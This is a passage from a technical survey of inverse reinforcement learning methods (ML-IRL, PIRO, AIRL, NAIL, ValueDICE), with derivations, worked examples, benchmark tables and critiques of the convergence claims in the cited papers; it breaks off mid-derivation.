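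Later work focused most on replacing the repeated reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues describe a general scheme for non-adversarial methods that alternates one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward, so the policy doesn't have to be fully optimised for the current reward before the reward is updated again.

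## ML-IRL and PIRO: raising the likelihood of the demonstrations

In principle, f-IRL needs a complete run of reinforcement learning after every small change in the reward. ML-IRL (maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning) instead alternates between small updates to the policy and to the reward. PIRO (proximal inverse reward optimisation) adds a penalty meant to stop the reward from changing too fast. Both train a separate reward network, as f-IRL does, but they search for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable, so they don't have to estimate a density ratio.

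### Likelihood as a return gap

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the soft-optimal policy for the reward $r_\theta$. The discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions is

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Apart from the discounting, this is the objective of behavioural cloning. In cloning, $\theta$ parameterises the policy, which is fitted on the states in the recordings, whereas here it parameterises the reward. The policy then comes from planning with that reward in the real environment, so the demonstrations also affect behaviour in states the expert never visited.

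A soft-optimal policy gives each action the log-probability $Q - V$. Writing out $Q$ turns this into

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = r_\theta(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s_{t+1})] - V_\theta(s_t).$$

Now add these terms up along the expert's trajectory. Each later state's value appears once with a plus sign, as a destination, and once with a minus sign, as a starting point, and the discounts agree, so the two cancel. Only the expert's rewards and the value of the first state remain. That value is the reward plus entropy that $\pi_\theta$ collects, so

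$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R_\theta] - H(\pi_\theta),$$

where $R_\theta$ is the discounted total reward. The log-likelihood is the return gap minus the learner's entropy, which is the maximum-entropy objective with its sign flipped.

In the A/B case, a learner with no reward gap chooses each button half the time. Expert and learner then have equal returns, so the log-likelihood is minus the learner's entropy, −0.69. With the right gap of 1.39, the returns are equal again, but the learner's entropy is lower and the log-likelihood is −0.50, the highest any policy can reach.

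The cancellation uses the ordinary average over next states, so it also holds in random environments, where f-IRL's derivation fails. With only a few recordings from such an environment, the cancellation is approximate because the recorded next states are a small sample.

The gradient is simple too. $V_\theta$ at the first state is the most that any policy can collect, and at a maximum a small change of policy makes no first-order difference. Only the direct effect of the reward counts:

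$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is the maximum-entropy gradient again with its sign flipped, so the update raises the reward wherever the expert visits more often than the learner. Both averages are computed directly from trajectories. Unlike f-IRL's gradient, it also works for rewards that depend on actions.

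Economists have used the same model for decades. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that soft-optimal behaviour is statistically identical to "dynamic discrete choice", in which a person receives a random private bonus for each option, drawn from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, and picks the best option. John Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm of 1987 fits such models by maximum likelihood, solving the planning problem again for each trial reward. Researchers have applied the approach to retirement, teacher attendance and mammography decisions, where there are few enough states to solve the problem repeatedly.

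### Taking turns in small steps

ML-IRL is meant for problems where the repeated planning is too expensive. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, replace the nested loop with a single one:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy once, by making each action's probability proportional to $\exp Q$.
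3. Run the new policy for one trajectory, and draw one trajectory from the expert's recordings.
4. Add up the reward gradients along each trajectory, subtract the learner's sum from the expert's, and move the reward parameters a small step in that direction.

In the A/B case, one round of policy improvement gives the soft-optimal policy because there are no later choices to account for. ML-IRL therefore takes the same steps as the forward-KL version of f-IRL. With a step size of 1, the log-likelihood rises from −0.69 to −0.56, −0.52 and then −0.51. In longer problems, the new policy is only partly adapted to the reward, because the Q-function in step 1 is computed as if the agent will keep following its old policy.

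Nobody can compute the soft Q-function exactly for robots, so Zeng and colleagues train soft actor-critic for ten episodes, starting from the previous round's networks, and then take one reward step using five expert trajectories and five from the current policy. f-IRL's experiments had already used a similar shortcut, without a proof that it converges. In practice the two algorithms run almost the same loop, and ML-IRL mainly adds a simpler gradient and a convergence theorem.

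The label "non-adversarial" fits this method's updates better than its objective, which is the min-max problem of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) themselves write it as a saddle point in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*. In the adversarial scheme that Chen and colleagues describe, each round finds the reward that best separates the expert from the current policy, then fully trains a policy on it. Suppose rewards in the A/B case must lie between −1 and 1. The expert chooses A more often than the learner does, so the first reward is 1 for A and −1 for B, and the learner starts choosing A 88% of the time. This is more often than the expert does, so the reward reverses and the learner drops to 12%. The log-likelihood falls from −0.53 to −1.73, and the swings never end. Small gradient steps on the same objective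 raise the log-likelihood smoothly to its maximum.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

When policy and reward updates alternate, the policy may lag too far behind the reward. Each round of policy improvement multiplies the error in the soft Q-function by at most $\gamma$, and each reward step adds new error in proportion to its size. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal reward steps, the error can build up to ten times what a single step adds. Zeng and colleagues therefore make the reward steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the planned number of rounds. They prove that the policy's average lag and the average squared gradient both shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving either takes about four times as many rounds.

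If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the likelihood is concave, so the algorithm approaches the best reward of that form as the gradient goes to zero. With a neural network, the gradient can also reach zero at a poor reward. In an extreme case, all the network's hidden units could output zero for every input. The reward would then be constant and the learner would act at random, but the gradient would be zero, so the theorem's convergence criterion would be met.

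The theorem has three assumptions:

- Under every policy, the agent keeps returning to all parts of the state space and forgets where it started at a steady rate. A one-way door would violate this.
- The reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters. Strictly speaking, the networks in the experiments fail this test, because their ReLU units have a kink.
- Step 1 computes the soft Q-function exactly.

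Zhang and colleagues, who include the whole original team, single out the assumption of an exact Q-function as unrealistic. In their version, a network learns the soft Q-function with a single update per round, and the reward changes more slowly. They prove convergence for very wide two-layer networks, with an error that disappears as the width grows. In the same limit, the problem becomes nearly concave, so a stationary point is close to optimal. But the rate falls to $K^{-1/8}$, so halving the average squared gradient may take 256 times as many rounds. They also say the algorithm recovers the true reward, but they only bound the difference in likelihood between the true and learned rewards, and very different rewards can have the same likelihood.

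### PIRO's guarantee

ML-IRL's theorem allows individual updates to make things worse. Chen and colleagues wanted every update to raise the likelihood, and called their framework trust region reward optimisation, or TRRO. Its name and design come from TRPO, the policy-training method that GAIL uses. TRRO freezes the policy at $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the optimal policy for the old reward, and defines a surrogate for the likelihood:

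$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[R_\theta] - H(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

The surrogate is easy to compute, since changing the reward doesn't require a new policy. At the old reward it has the same value and slope as the true log-likelihood. Elsewhere it overestimates it, because a real learner would adapt to the new reward and collect more of it. Suppose the learner in the A/B case starts at 50%, B's reward stays at 0 and A's rises to $g$. The surrogate is $0.3g - 0.69$, which increases without bound as $g$ grows. The true log-likelihood peaks at $g = 1.39$, and beyond about 3.3 it is lower than at the start.

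To correct for the optimism, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty. Let $e$ be the largest change in reward for any state and action. They prove that

$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - C e, \qquad C = \frac{2|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{|A|\big[(5-\gamma)\, r_{\max} + (2+\gamma-\gamma^2)\log|A|\big]}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $r_{\max}$ is a bound on the rewards. TRRO chooses the reward that maximises the right-hand side. At the old reward that side equals the current likelihood, so its maximum can't be lower, and the new likelihood is at least as high as that maximum. The likelihood therefore never falls, provided that each policy is exactly optimal for its reward.

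The proof of this last step is correct, but $C$ is so large that the result is vacuous. With 4 actions, a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, $C$ is about 280,000. If the largest change in any reward is $e$, the expert's discounted total changes by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, and so does the frozen policy's. The surrogate can therefore rise by at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20e$ in this example, while the penalty is about $280{,}000\,e$. The penalty exceeds the gain for every change, so the best choice is always to keep the old reward.

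Other numbers don't help, because the first term of $C$ alone is $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is always larger than $2/(1-\gamma)$. Even for the A/B decision, which has no later steps and so allows a discount of zero, $C$ is about 17, while the surrogate gains only 0.6 per unit of $e$. The exact TRRO update is therefore always zero, and the likelihood "never falls" only because it stays constant.

A tighter constant alone wouldn't fix this. Kang proves that changing each entry of a soft Q-function by at most some amount changes the soft value by at most the same amount. A short argument from there shows that $2/(1-\gamma)$ is a valid constant, which is 20 instead of 280,000. But the surrogate can gain at most that much per unit of $e$, so the lower bound still can't rise above its starting value.

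The problem is that the penalty grows in proportion to the change in reward, as does the gain, so small steps are no better than large ones. TRPO's penalty is a KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the step, so the gain can always exceed the penalty if the step is small enough. A quadratic penalty would work here too, because the surrogate and the likelihood have the same slope at the old reward and the gap between them grows only quadratically. In the A/B case, $g^2/8$ is a valid penalty. Maximising $0.3g - g^2/8$ gives $g = 1.2$, which takes the learner from 50% to 77% in one update and raises the log-likelihood from −0.69 to −0.503.

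Gradient steps can guarantee a higher likelihood each time under the smoothness assumptions of Zeng and colleagues, given an exactly optimal policy, an exact gradient and a small enough step. Chen and colleagues argue that they can't. Under these conditions, plain gradient ascent has the property that TRRO was designed to provide, and it changes the reward whenever the gradient is nonzero.

Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that the lower bound may have a local maximum at the old reward. They call this a known limitation of such methods and say that addressing it would need a wider search, which they leave outside the paper's scope. But a wider search would find nothing better, because the old reward is the bound's global maximum.

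### The version that runs

PIRO replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient $\mu$. It also replaces the largest change in reward with the square root of the summed squared changes over a sample of state-action pairs. PIRO raises $\mu$ by half if this measure is more than 1.5 times a target, and lowers $\mu$ by a third if the measure is less than the target divided by 1.5. These adjustments are meant to keep the reward from changing too quickly or too slowly. Replacing $C$ removes the guarantee, because the proof needs the large constant.

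Chen and colleagues compared the two penalties on CartPole, in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right and earns a point per step. The theoretical $C$ is about 111,374, while the adaptive coefficient stayed between 0.001 and 10. The adaptive version finished with a score of 314 and the theoretical version with 19, roughly what random pushing achieves. They report that the theoretical version made some progress, but more slowly and less steadily. An exact update would have made none, so any progress must have come from the approximations.

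PIRO lets the user choose how many gradient steps to take on the reward in each round, and the published setting is one step for all nine robot tasks. At that step the new reward still equals the old one, so the penalty is zero and at its minimum. (Its gradient is formally undefined there, and the natural value is zero.) If the experiments used exactly these settings, the penalty had no effect on the update and PIRO's reward step was the same as ML-IRL's. PIRO's results also changed little when Chen and colleagues varied the target and the two factors of 1.5. They present this as robustness, but the results would also change little if the penalty did nothing. A run with $\mu = 0$ and everything else unchanged would show whether the penalty had any effect.

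### The benchmark

PIRO's main test covers five MuJoCo tasks and four harder ones, in which an ant robot crosses mazes of three sizes and a robot hand manipulates a pen. Each of the 13 methods had one expert trajectory per task, or ten for the pen task. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | Expert | PIRO | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | GAIL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 3,590 | 980 | 997 | 1,632 |
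| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 1,848 | 470 | 508 | 418 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 3,023 | 244 | 4,158 | 384 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,425 | 362 | 3,536 | 1,034 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 3,826 | −1 | 1,299 | 221 |
| Ant, small maze | 35.6 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| Ant, medium maze | 26.9 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Ant, large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
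| Pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −752 | −65 | −9 | 44 |
| Seconds per iteration | – | 96–178 | 93–166 | 7–57 | 16–85 | 3–14 | – |

IQ-Learn, which has its own section below, learns a soft Q-function and computes the reward from it. PIRO had the highest score on every task except the hopper, where GAIL scored highest. PIRO's lead over ML-IRL was moderate on the five standard tasks and very large in the mazes, where no other method scored above 12. Its learning curves were steadier than ML-IRL's overall, though they fluctuated in the mazes. It scored higher than the expert on four tasks, which is a good result for control but not evidence that it imitated the expert more closely.

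Chen and colleagues attribute PIRO's longer run time to its controlled reward updates. ML-IRL doesn't control its updates this way and takes almost as long, so most of the time must go into something the two methods share, such as training the policy and collecting trajectories.

They also tried PIRO on real behaviour, using twenty 12-minute videos of meerkats in a zoo. The task was to predict which of 25 actions a meerkat would take next, based on its location and the number of other meerkats nearby. There is no true reward to score against, so they compared how often real and simulated meerkats moved between zones. PIRO had the lowest error. IQ-Learn and AIRL, an adversarial method that did badly on most of the robot tasks, also had low errors.

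### Why the numbers disagree

f-IRL's 980 on the ant is hard to reconcile with other results. The ant task pays one point per step for staying healthy, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot that simply stands still scores about 1,000. In Ni and colleagues' original experiments, f-IRL's forward-KL version reached 82% of the same expert's return, or about 4,860. All the figures below are for one expert trajectory.

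| Method on Ant | Method's own paper | Zeng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | about 4,860 | 4,572 | 4,854 | 980 |
| ML-IRL | 4,984 | 4,984 | 4,920 | 5,383 |
| IQ-Learn | 4,363 | 4,363 (copied) | 4,363 (copied) | 3,590 |
| GAIL | – | 1,154 | 1,108 | 997 |

Two reruns of f-IRL came close to the original results, although the teams behind them overlap. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, f-IRL failed on all nine tasks, including the half-cheetah, where Ni and colleagues had reported 94% of the expert's return. The most likely explanation is the set-up. Chen and colleagues standardised batch size and training length, kept each method's other original settings, and used a newer version of the simulated tasks. f-IRL would be especially sensitive to batch size because its gradient needs sums over complete trajectories, and PIRO's batch of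 256 state-action pairs is about a quarter of one episode. This is a guess, but it would explain why f-IRL failed on every task. In any case, the 980 is weak evidence about f-IRL.

IQ-Learn's shortfall is more believable, because other groups had trouble with it too. Zeng and colleagues found its training unstable, and for the ant and the humanoid they reported the original paper's scores instead of their own. Zhang and colleagues did the same for three tasks. The copied ant score can mislead, because the original paper used a weaker expert. IQ-Learn's 4,363 was 93% of that expert's score of 4,700, but it is only 74% of the score of the stronger expert in the later papers. In Chen and colleagues' own runs, IQ-Learn reached 61% of the stronger expert's return.

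GAIL's scores also vary between papers. On the walker with one trajectory, it scored 1,113 for Zeng and colleagues and 4,158 for Chen and colleagues, a difference larger than most gaps between methods in either paper. ML-IRL is the most consistent of the four on the ant, although two of its three scores come from its developers, who also found it only slightly ahead of f-IRL, with 4,984 against 4,572 on the ant and 4,505 against 4,464 on the walker. On the half-cheetah, f-IRL beat the version of ML-IRL whose reward includes actions. Having a convergence theorem evidently adds little performance when the two methods run nearly the same loop.

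### Stabilising the contest

Researchers who favour adversarial methods respond that the min-max game should be better engineered rather than replaced, and the evidence on stability gives them some support. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments with one humanoid demonstration, GAIL scored 3,016 with a spread of 714 between runs, while ML-IRL with actions in its reward scored 5,241 with a spread of 72. But with ten demonstrations, ML-IRL's spread grew to 608 on the humanoid and 733 on the walker, compared with 359 and 62 for GAIL.

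More demonstrations also closed much of the gap between GAIL and ML-IRL on the ant. GAIL's score rose from 1,154 with one demonstration to 3,043 with five and 4,234 with ten, while ML-IRL's stayed near 5,000. On the humanoid, GAIL hardly improved. Benchmarks with a single demonstration therefore show adversarial training at its weakest, though on some tasks it remains weak with more data.

Tuning adversarial methods has had mixed results. Chirra and colleagues list earlier work that stabilised the discriminator with better loss functions, network designs and regularisers. These choices matter a great deal. On the half-cheetah task in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial methods' scores ranged from 0.3 to 9,645. But Zeng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Ni and colleagues all report that AIRL performed badly even after extensive tuning.

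Chirra and colleagues focus on the reward-assignment function, which turns the density ratio $u$ into the learner's reward. The last two columns below give the function's value at the start of the A/B case, where $u$ is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

| Method | Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $\log(1+u)$ | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| AIRL | $\log u$ | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| GAIL-heuristic | $-\log(1+1/u)$ | −0.49 | −1.25 |
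| FAIRL | $-u\log u$ | −0.75 | 0.37 |

All four rewards carry the same information about $u$, but they affect the learner differently. The GAIL reward is always positive, so the learner gains by prolonging the episode in a task that can end early. The GAIL-heuristic reward is always negative, which favours ending the episode. The FAIRL reward comes from inserting the forward KL generator directly, with a minus sign, and in the A/B case it initially moves the learner away from the expert.

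Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for new functions, starting from these four. The model combined them in pairs, then did the same with the candidates that scored best on a small version of the game Space Invaders, generation after generation. Candidates didn't have to correspond to any f-divergence, so no convergence theory covers the winning function. It beat the four originals in tests on simulated robots and other small games, with ten demonstrations and 16 runs per method. It also worked with policy-training algorithms that weren't used in the search.

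Chirra and colleagues justify staying with adversarial training by arguing that non-adversarial methods have a mixed record and are hard to adapt to demonstrations without actions. Their examples of the second problem are IQ-Learn and the related ValueDICE, neither of which trains a separate reward network. But f-IRL and ML-IRL don't have this problem, since both can learn from states alone. Chirra and colleagues compared their reward function only with other adversarial ones, and Chen and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include it, so there is still no direct test of the best adversarial reward against ML-IRL or PIRO.

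## AIRL and NAIL: a reward that stays valid when the policy changes

AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) runs almost the same loop as GAIL, but the reward it learns can be used to train a new policy. Arenz and Neumann argue that AIRL isn't really adversarial, and that a different derivation explains it better. They call their framework non-adversarial imitation learning, or NAIL.

AIRL and NAIL both start from the problem that a large policy update makes the reward invalid. For the reverse KL, this reward is $\log u$. Unlike f-IRL and ML-IRL, NAIL keeps the density ratio as the reward, but measures it against a fixed earlier policy and penalises the learner for moving away from that policy.

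### Bounding the reverse KL

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that produced the classifier's training samples, $\rho_{\text{old}}$ its occupancy measure, and $u_{\text{old}} = \rho_E/\rho_{\text{old}}$ the density ratio. For any new policy $\pi$, inserting $\rho_{\text{old}}$ into the reverse KL splits it in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) = -\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log u_{\text{old}}(s,a)] + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_{\text{old}}).$$

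The first term is an ordinary reinforcement learning objective with a fixed reward. The second is harder to handle because it depends on the new policy's occupancy measure, which is unknown until that policy has run.

The remedy is to replace the second term with something larger that is easy to compute. Two policies' trajectories differ at least as much as any summary of those trajectories, so the KL between trajectory distributions is at least as large as the KL between occupancy measures. In the trajectory version the environment terms cancel, as they did for behavioural cloning, leaving only the action probabilities. If discounting is treated as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends after each step, the result is

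$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) \le -\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log u_{\text{old}}(s,a)] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\right].$$

At $\pi = \pi_{\text{old}}$ the penalty is zero and the two sides are equal. Any policy that lowers the right-hand side therefore has a lower reverse KL than the old policy, however differently it behaves. The algorithm then sets $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to the new policy, retrains the classifier and repeats. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting statistical models with hidden variables, also alternates between making a bound tight at the current estimate and optimising that bound.

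Arenz and Neumann write the penalty with weight 1 instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With that weight, the learner solves an entropy-regularised problem with the reward

$$r(s,a) = \log u_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s).$$

In a one-step problem such as the A/B case, the two weights agree. In longer problems the difference matters a great deal.

### One update in the A/B case

The learner starts by choosing A 50% of the time, so $\log u$ is 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B. Without a penalty, the learner switched to A every time. With the penalty, that switch gives a reward of 0.47 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of −0.22, which is no better than staying at 50%. The best choice is 80%, where the expected reward and the penalty are both 0.19 and the reverse KL is zero.

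Adding $\log \pi_{\text{old}} = -0.69$ to both log-ratios gives rewards of −0.22 and −1.61. These are $\ln 0.8$ and $\ln 0.2$, the logarithms of the expert's probabilities, and their gap is still 1.39. The learner would also reach 80% in one update from any other starting point.

In the first round, the extra term adds the same amount to both buttons, so it doesn't change which one the learner prefers. It matters in the second round. Once the learner is at 80%, $\log u$ is zero for both buttons and, on its own, would send a learner back to 50%, as GAIL's final reward would. With the extra term, NAIL's rewards are still $\ln 0.8$ and $\ln 0.2$, so the learner stays at 80%, and a new learner trained on them would also end up there.

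All this assumes that the classifier gives the exact density ratio. If it overestimates $\log u$ at A by 0.5, one update takes the learner to 87% instead of 80%. Adversarial convergence proofs also assume an optimal classifier, but large updates make this assumption harder to satisfy. The classifier is trained only on states that the expert or the old policy visited, and a policy that changes a lot can reach other states, where the classifier's output is unreliable. So there is a practical reason to limit the updates even when the bound is correct.

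### The missing factor

With weight 1, the supposed upper bound on the reverse KL is actually a lower bound. Splitting each occupancy measure into a state marginal and a policy shows that it falls short of the reverse KL by exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s) \,\|\, \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\big),$$

the divergence between the new and old state marginals. The error enters where Arenz and Neumann expand the trajectory KL, which should be a discounted sum over steps. They multiply that sum by $1-\gamma$, turning it into an average.

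A small extension of the A/B case shows the effect. Each button now leads to a room where the agent stays and makes no more decisions, and the discount is 0.5. Half of the occupancy measure is then at the buttons and half in the rooms. The expert still chooses A 80% of the time.

The learner now receives $\log u$ for being in room A as well as the reward for pressing A, so a mismatch counts twice. A full optimisation raises its probability of pressing A from 50% to 94%, the next returns it to 50%, and the cycle repeats forever. During the return to 50%, the reverse KL rises from 0.08 to 0.22 even though the objective improves, which contradicts the lemma behind NAIL's convergence theorem. With a discount of 0.9, each update multiplies the error in the log-odds by nine and reverses its sign, so the learner soon alternates between almost always pressing A and almost always pressing B.

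With the penalty at its correct weight of 2, the learner goes directly from 50% to 80%. In general, the same correction is to multiply $\log u_{\text{old}}$ by $1-\gamma$ in the reward, changing nothing else. At a typical discount of 0.99, this reduces the density ratio's weight to a hundredth of what it was, so keeping the guarantee means each update changes the policy much less.

Two of the theory's conclusions don't depend on the factor. First, the uncorrected objective has the same slope as the reverse KL at the old policy, so sufficiently small updates still reduce the divergence. Second, the final reward is stationary, because when the learner matches the expert, $\log u$ is zero and the reward is $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, whose soft-optimal policy is the expert's. But the claim that the uncorrected version is safe with arbitrarily large updates fails, and that was its main advantage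 over adversarial training.

### AIRL's classifier

Fu and colleagues introduced AIRL in 2017, three years before NAIL. They gave the classifier an unusual form, with the learner's own action probability built in:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The only trainable part is the network $f$. An action can be common in the learner's data simply because the current policy gives it high probability. The $\pi$ in the denominator accounts for this, so $f$ doesn't have to.

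The log-odds of this classifier are $f - \log \pi$, and they equal $\log u$ when the classifier is optimal. Solving for $f$ gives $\log u + \log \pi$, which is the uncorrected NAIL reward. The policy step matches too. AIRL uses the log-odds as the learner's reward, and their $\log \pi$ term changes with the policy, so maximising their average is the same as maximising $f$ plus entropy. AIRL is therefore an instance of NAIL, as Arenz and Neumann say, and it has the same missing factor. In the two-room example, AIRL would cycle between 50% and 94% if it optimised the policy fully each round.

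The original AIRL experiments trained the policy with TRPO, which keeps updates small. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Distribution Matching* notes that combining AIRL with more data-efficient methods such as soft actor-critic "is not straightforward". Ni and colleagues used soft actor-critic in their unsuccessful AIRL runs. Those runs may have failed partly from overshooting, because soft actor-critic can move the policy further between classifier updates, but this is a guess.

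AIRL's classifier descends from an earlier one, GAN-GCL, which judged whole trajectories. That version had a cleaner theoretical basis but very noisy training. With 50 demonstrations and five runs per method, Fu and colleagues obtained these average scores:

| Task | Expert | AIRL | GAIL | GAN-GCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −226.0 | −261.5 |
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 1,238.6 | 1,358.7 | 460.6 |
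| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 140.2 | −10.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,811.2 | 1,839.8 | 1,642.8 | −670.7 |

Judging single steps was evidently the important change. AIRL and GAIL were about equally good at imitation, so learning a reusable reward cost little.

### Separating reward from shaping

A reward of $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ is stationary, but it only tells a new learner to copy the expert's choices. If someone swaps the wires in the A/B case, it still favours the left button. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term:

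$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The term $h$ is meant to absorb the value of each state, which depends on the environment, leaving the reward itself in $g$. After training, the user discards $h$ and trains new policies on $g$. Under several conditions, which a later section covers, $g$ is the true reward plus a constant.

The split can work before the learner matches the expert. NAIL's reward can also be written as $\log(\rho_E(s)/\rho_{\text{old}}(s)) + \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. If the expert is soft-optimal for a reward that depends only on the state, and transitions are deterministic, then $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ equals the true reward plus $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$. The log ratio also depends only on the state, so $g$ can include it. During training, $g$ therefore contains the true reward plus a bonus for states the learner visits less often than the expert, and this bonus disappears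 once the distributions match.

The restriction lowers performance when the goal is plain imitation. On the half-cheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the unrestricted version. Kang points out a different problem when transitions are random. The ideal $f$ doesn't depend on which state the agent lands in, but $\gamma h(s')$ does, so the classifier may be unable to reach its optimum. Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces $h(s')$ with its average under a learned model of the environment. This removes the mismatch, apart from errors in the model, but doesn't by itself identify the true reward.

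*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Distribution Matching* separates the reward and value parts outside the classifier, by fitting them to $\log \pi_{\text{old}}$ with supervised learning. This leaves the classifier unrestricted, so it can compare things other than states and actions, such as a human demonstrator's hand positions.

### What AIRL optimises

Three papers explain AIRL differently. Fu and colleagues justify it as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations and so minimises the forward KL. Ni and colleagues accept that objective but say that AIRL approximates it with biased weights. Arenz and Neumann say that AIRL minimises the reverse KL.

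The first account depends on the classifier's gradient. Part of the maximum-entropy gradient is an average under the soft-optimal policy for $f$. Sampling from that policy takes a lot of computation, so one can instead estimate the average by importance sampling, which takes samples from another distribution and reweights them. Fu and colleagues show that the classifier's gradient looks like such an estimate, based on an equal mixture of expert and learner samples.

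However, the classifier's gradient uses the wrong weights. When the A/B learner chooses each button 50% of the time and $f$ equals the logarithm of its action probabilities, $f$ is −0.69 for both buttons. The mixture contains 65% A and 35% B. Recovering the learner's average from this mixture requires weights of 0.77 for A and 1.43 for B, but the gradient uses 1 for both, so the charge of bias is correct.

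The two gradients can point in the same direction even when the learner does not yet match the expert. In the example just given, the maximum-entropy gradient is 0.30 for A and −0.30 for B, and the classifier's is 0.15 and −0.15, so the wrong weights only halve it. The same happens in any problem where $f$ equals the log-probabilities of the current policy, because the classifier then outputs one half everywhere and its gradient is half the difference between the expert's average and the learner's. Arenz and Neumann's conclusion that the gradients agree only when the learner already matches the expert, where both are zero, is therefore slightly too strong.

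That special case no longer holds if both values of $f$ are set to zero. The soft-optimal policy stays at 50%, but the classifier's gradient becomes −0.07 for A and −0.27 for B, so it lowers both rewards, whereas maximum likelihood would raise A's. The gap between the rewards, which is all that matters in a one-step problem, still grows, but only a third as fast as under maximum likelihood. Training the classifier to convergence before changing the policy also moves $f$ away from the special case. The maximum-entropy argument therefore explains why some AIRL updates point in a sensible direction, but does not show that the algorithm as a whole maximises the likelihood.

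The reverse KL account is better, with the limits already described. If the classifier is optimal and the policy steps are small, each step reduces the reverse KL between state-action distributions. This is compatible with Ni and colleagues' claim that AIRL does not minimise the reverse KL between state marginals. The state-action divergence also depends on how the learner acts in each state, so the two divergences can rank imperfect policies differently.

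AIRL alternates between training a classifier and a policy, but the policy changes the classifier's output directly, because $\pi$ appears in the classifier's formula, and there is no single objective that one maximises and the other minimises. In that sense, Arenz and Neumann are right that AIRL is not adversarial. In his 2026 lecture note, Kang still describes it as a min-max method that, like other adversarial training, can fail to converge or can settle at a poor saddle point. The two-room example suggests that the warning about convergence is fair even if the explanation isn't quite right, because AIRL can oscillate with an exact classifier and no saddle point.

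Kang also objects to reading $f$ as a reward too early. Fu and colleagues took their one-step classifier from a single term of the trajectory version, but a true single-step classifier would have to account for all the histories that lead to a state. The extra term $\log(\rho_E(s)/\rho_{\text{old}}(s))$ accounts for those histories. When it is zero, the unrestricted $f$ equals $\log \pi_E$, which contains no more information than the expert's policy. Recovering a reward from it requires further assumptions, such as the split into $g$ and $h$.

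### Imitating without new interaction

So far the classifier has needed samples from the learner, which means running the learner after every update. A common shortcut reuses samples from earlier policies, but then the classifier compares the expert with a mixture of old learners. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, found a way to estimate the right divergence without any learner samples. Their method, ValueDICE, starts from another variational form of the reverse KL:

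$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) = \max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[x(s,a)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big].$$

The best $x$ is $-\log u$, up to a constant. Only the first average involves the learner's states. To remove it, they write $x$ as the difference between a new function $\nu$ at one step and its discounted expectation at the next:

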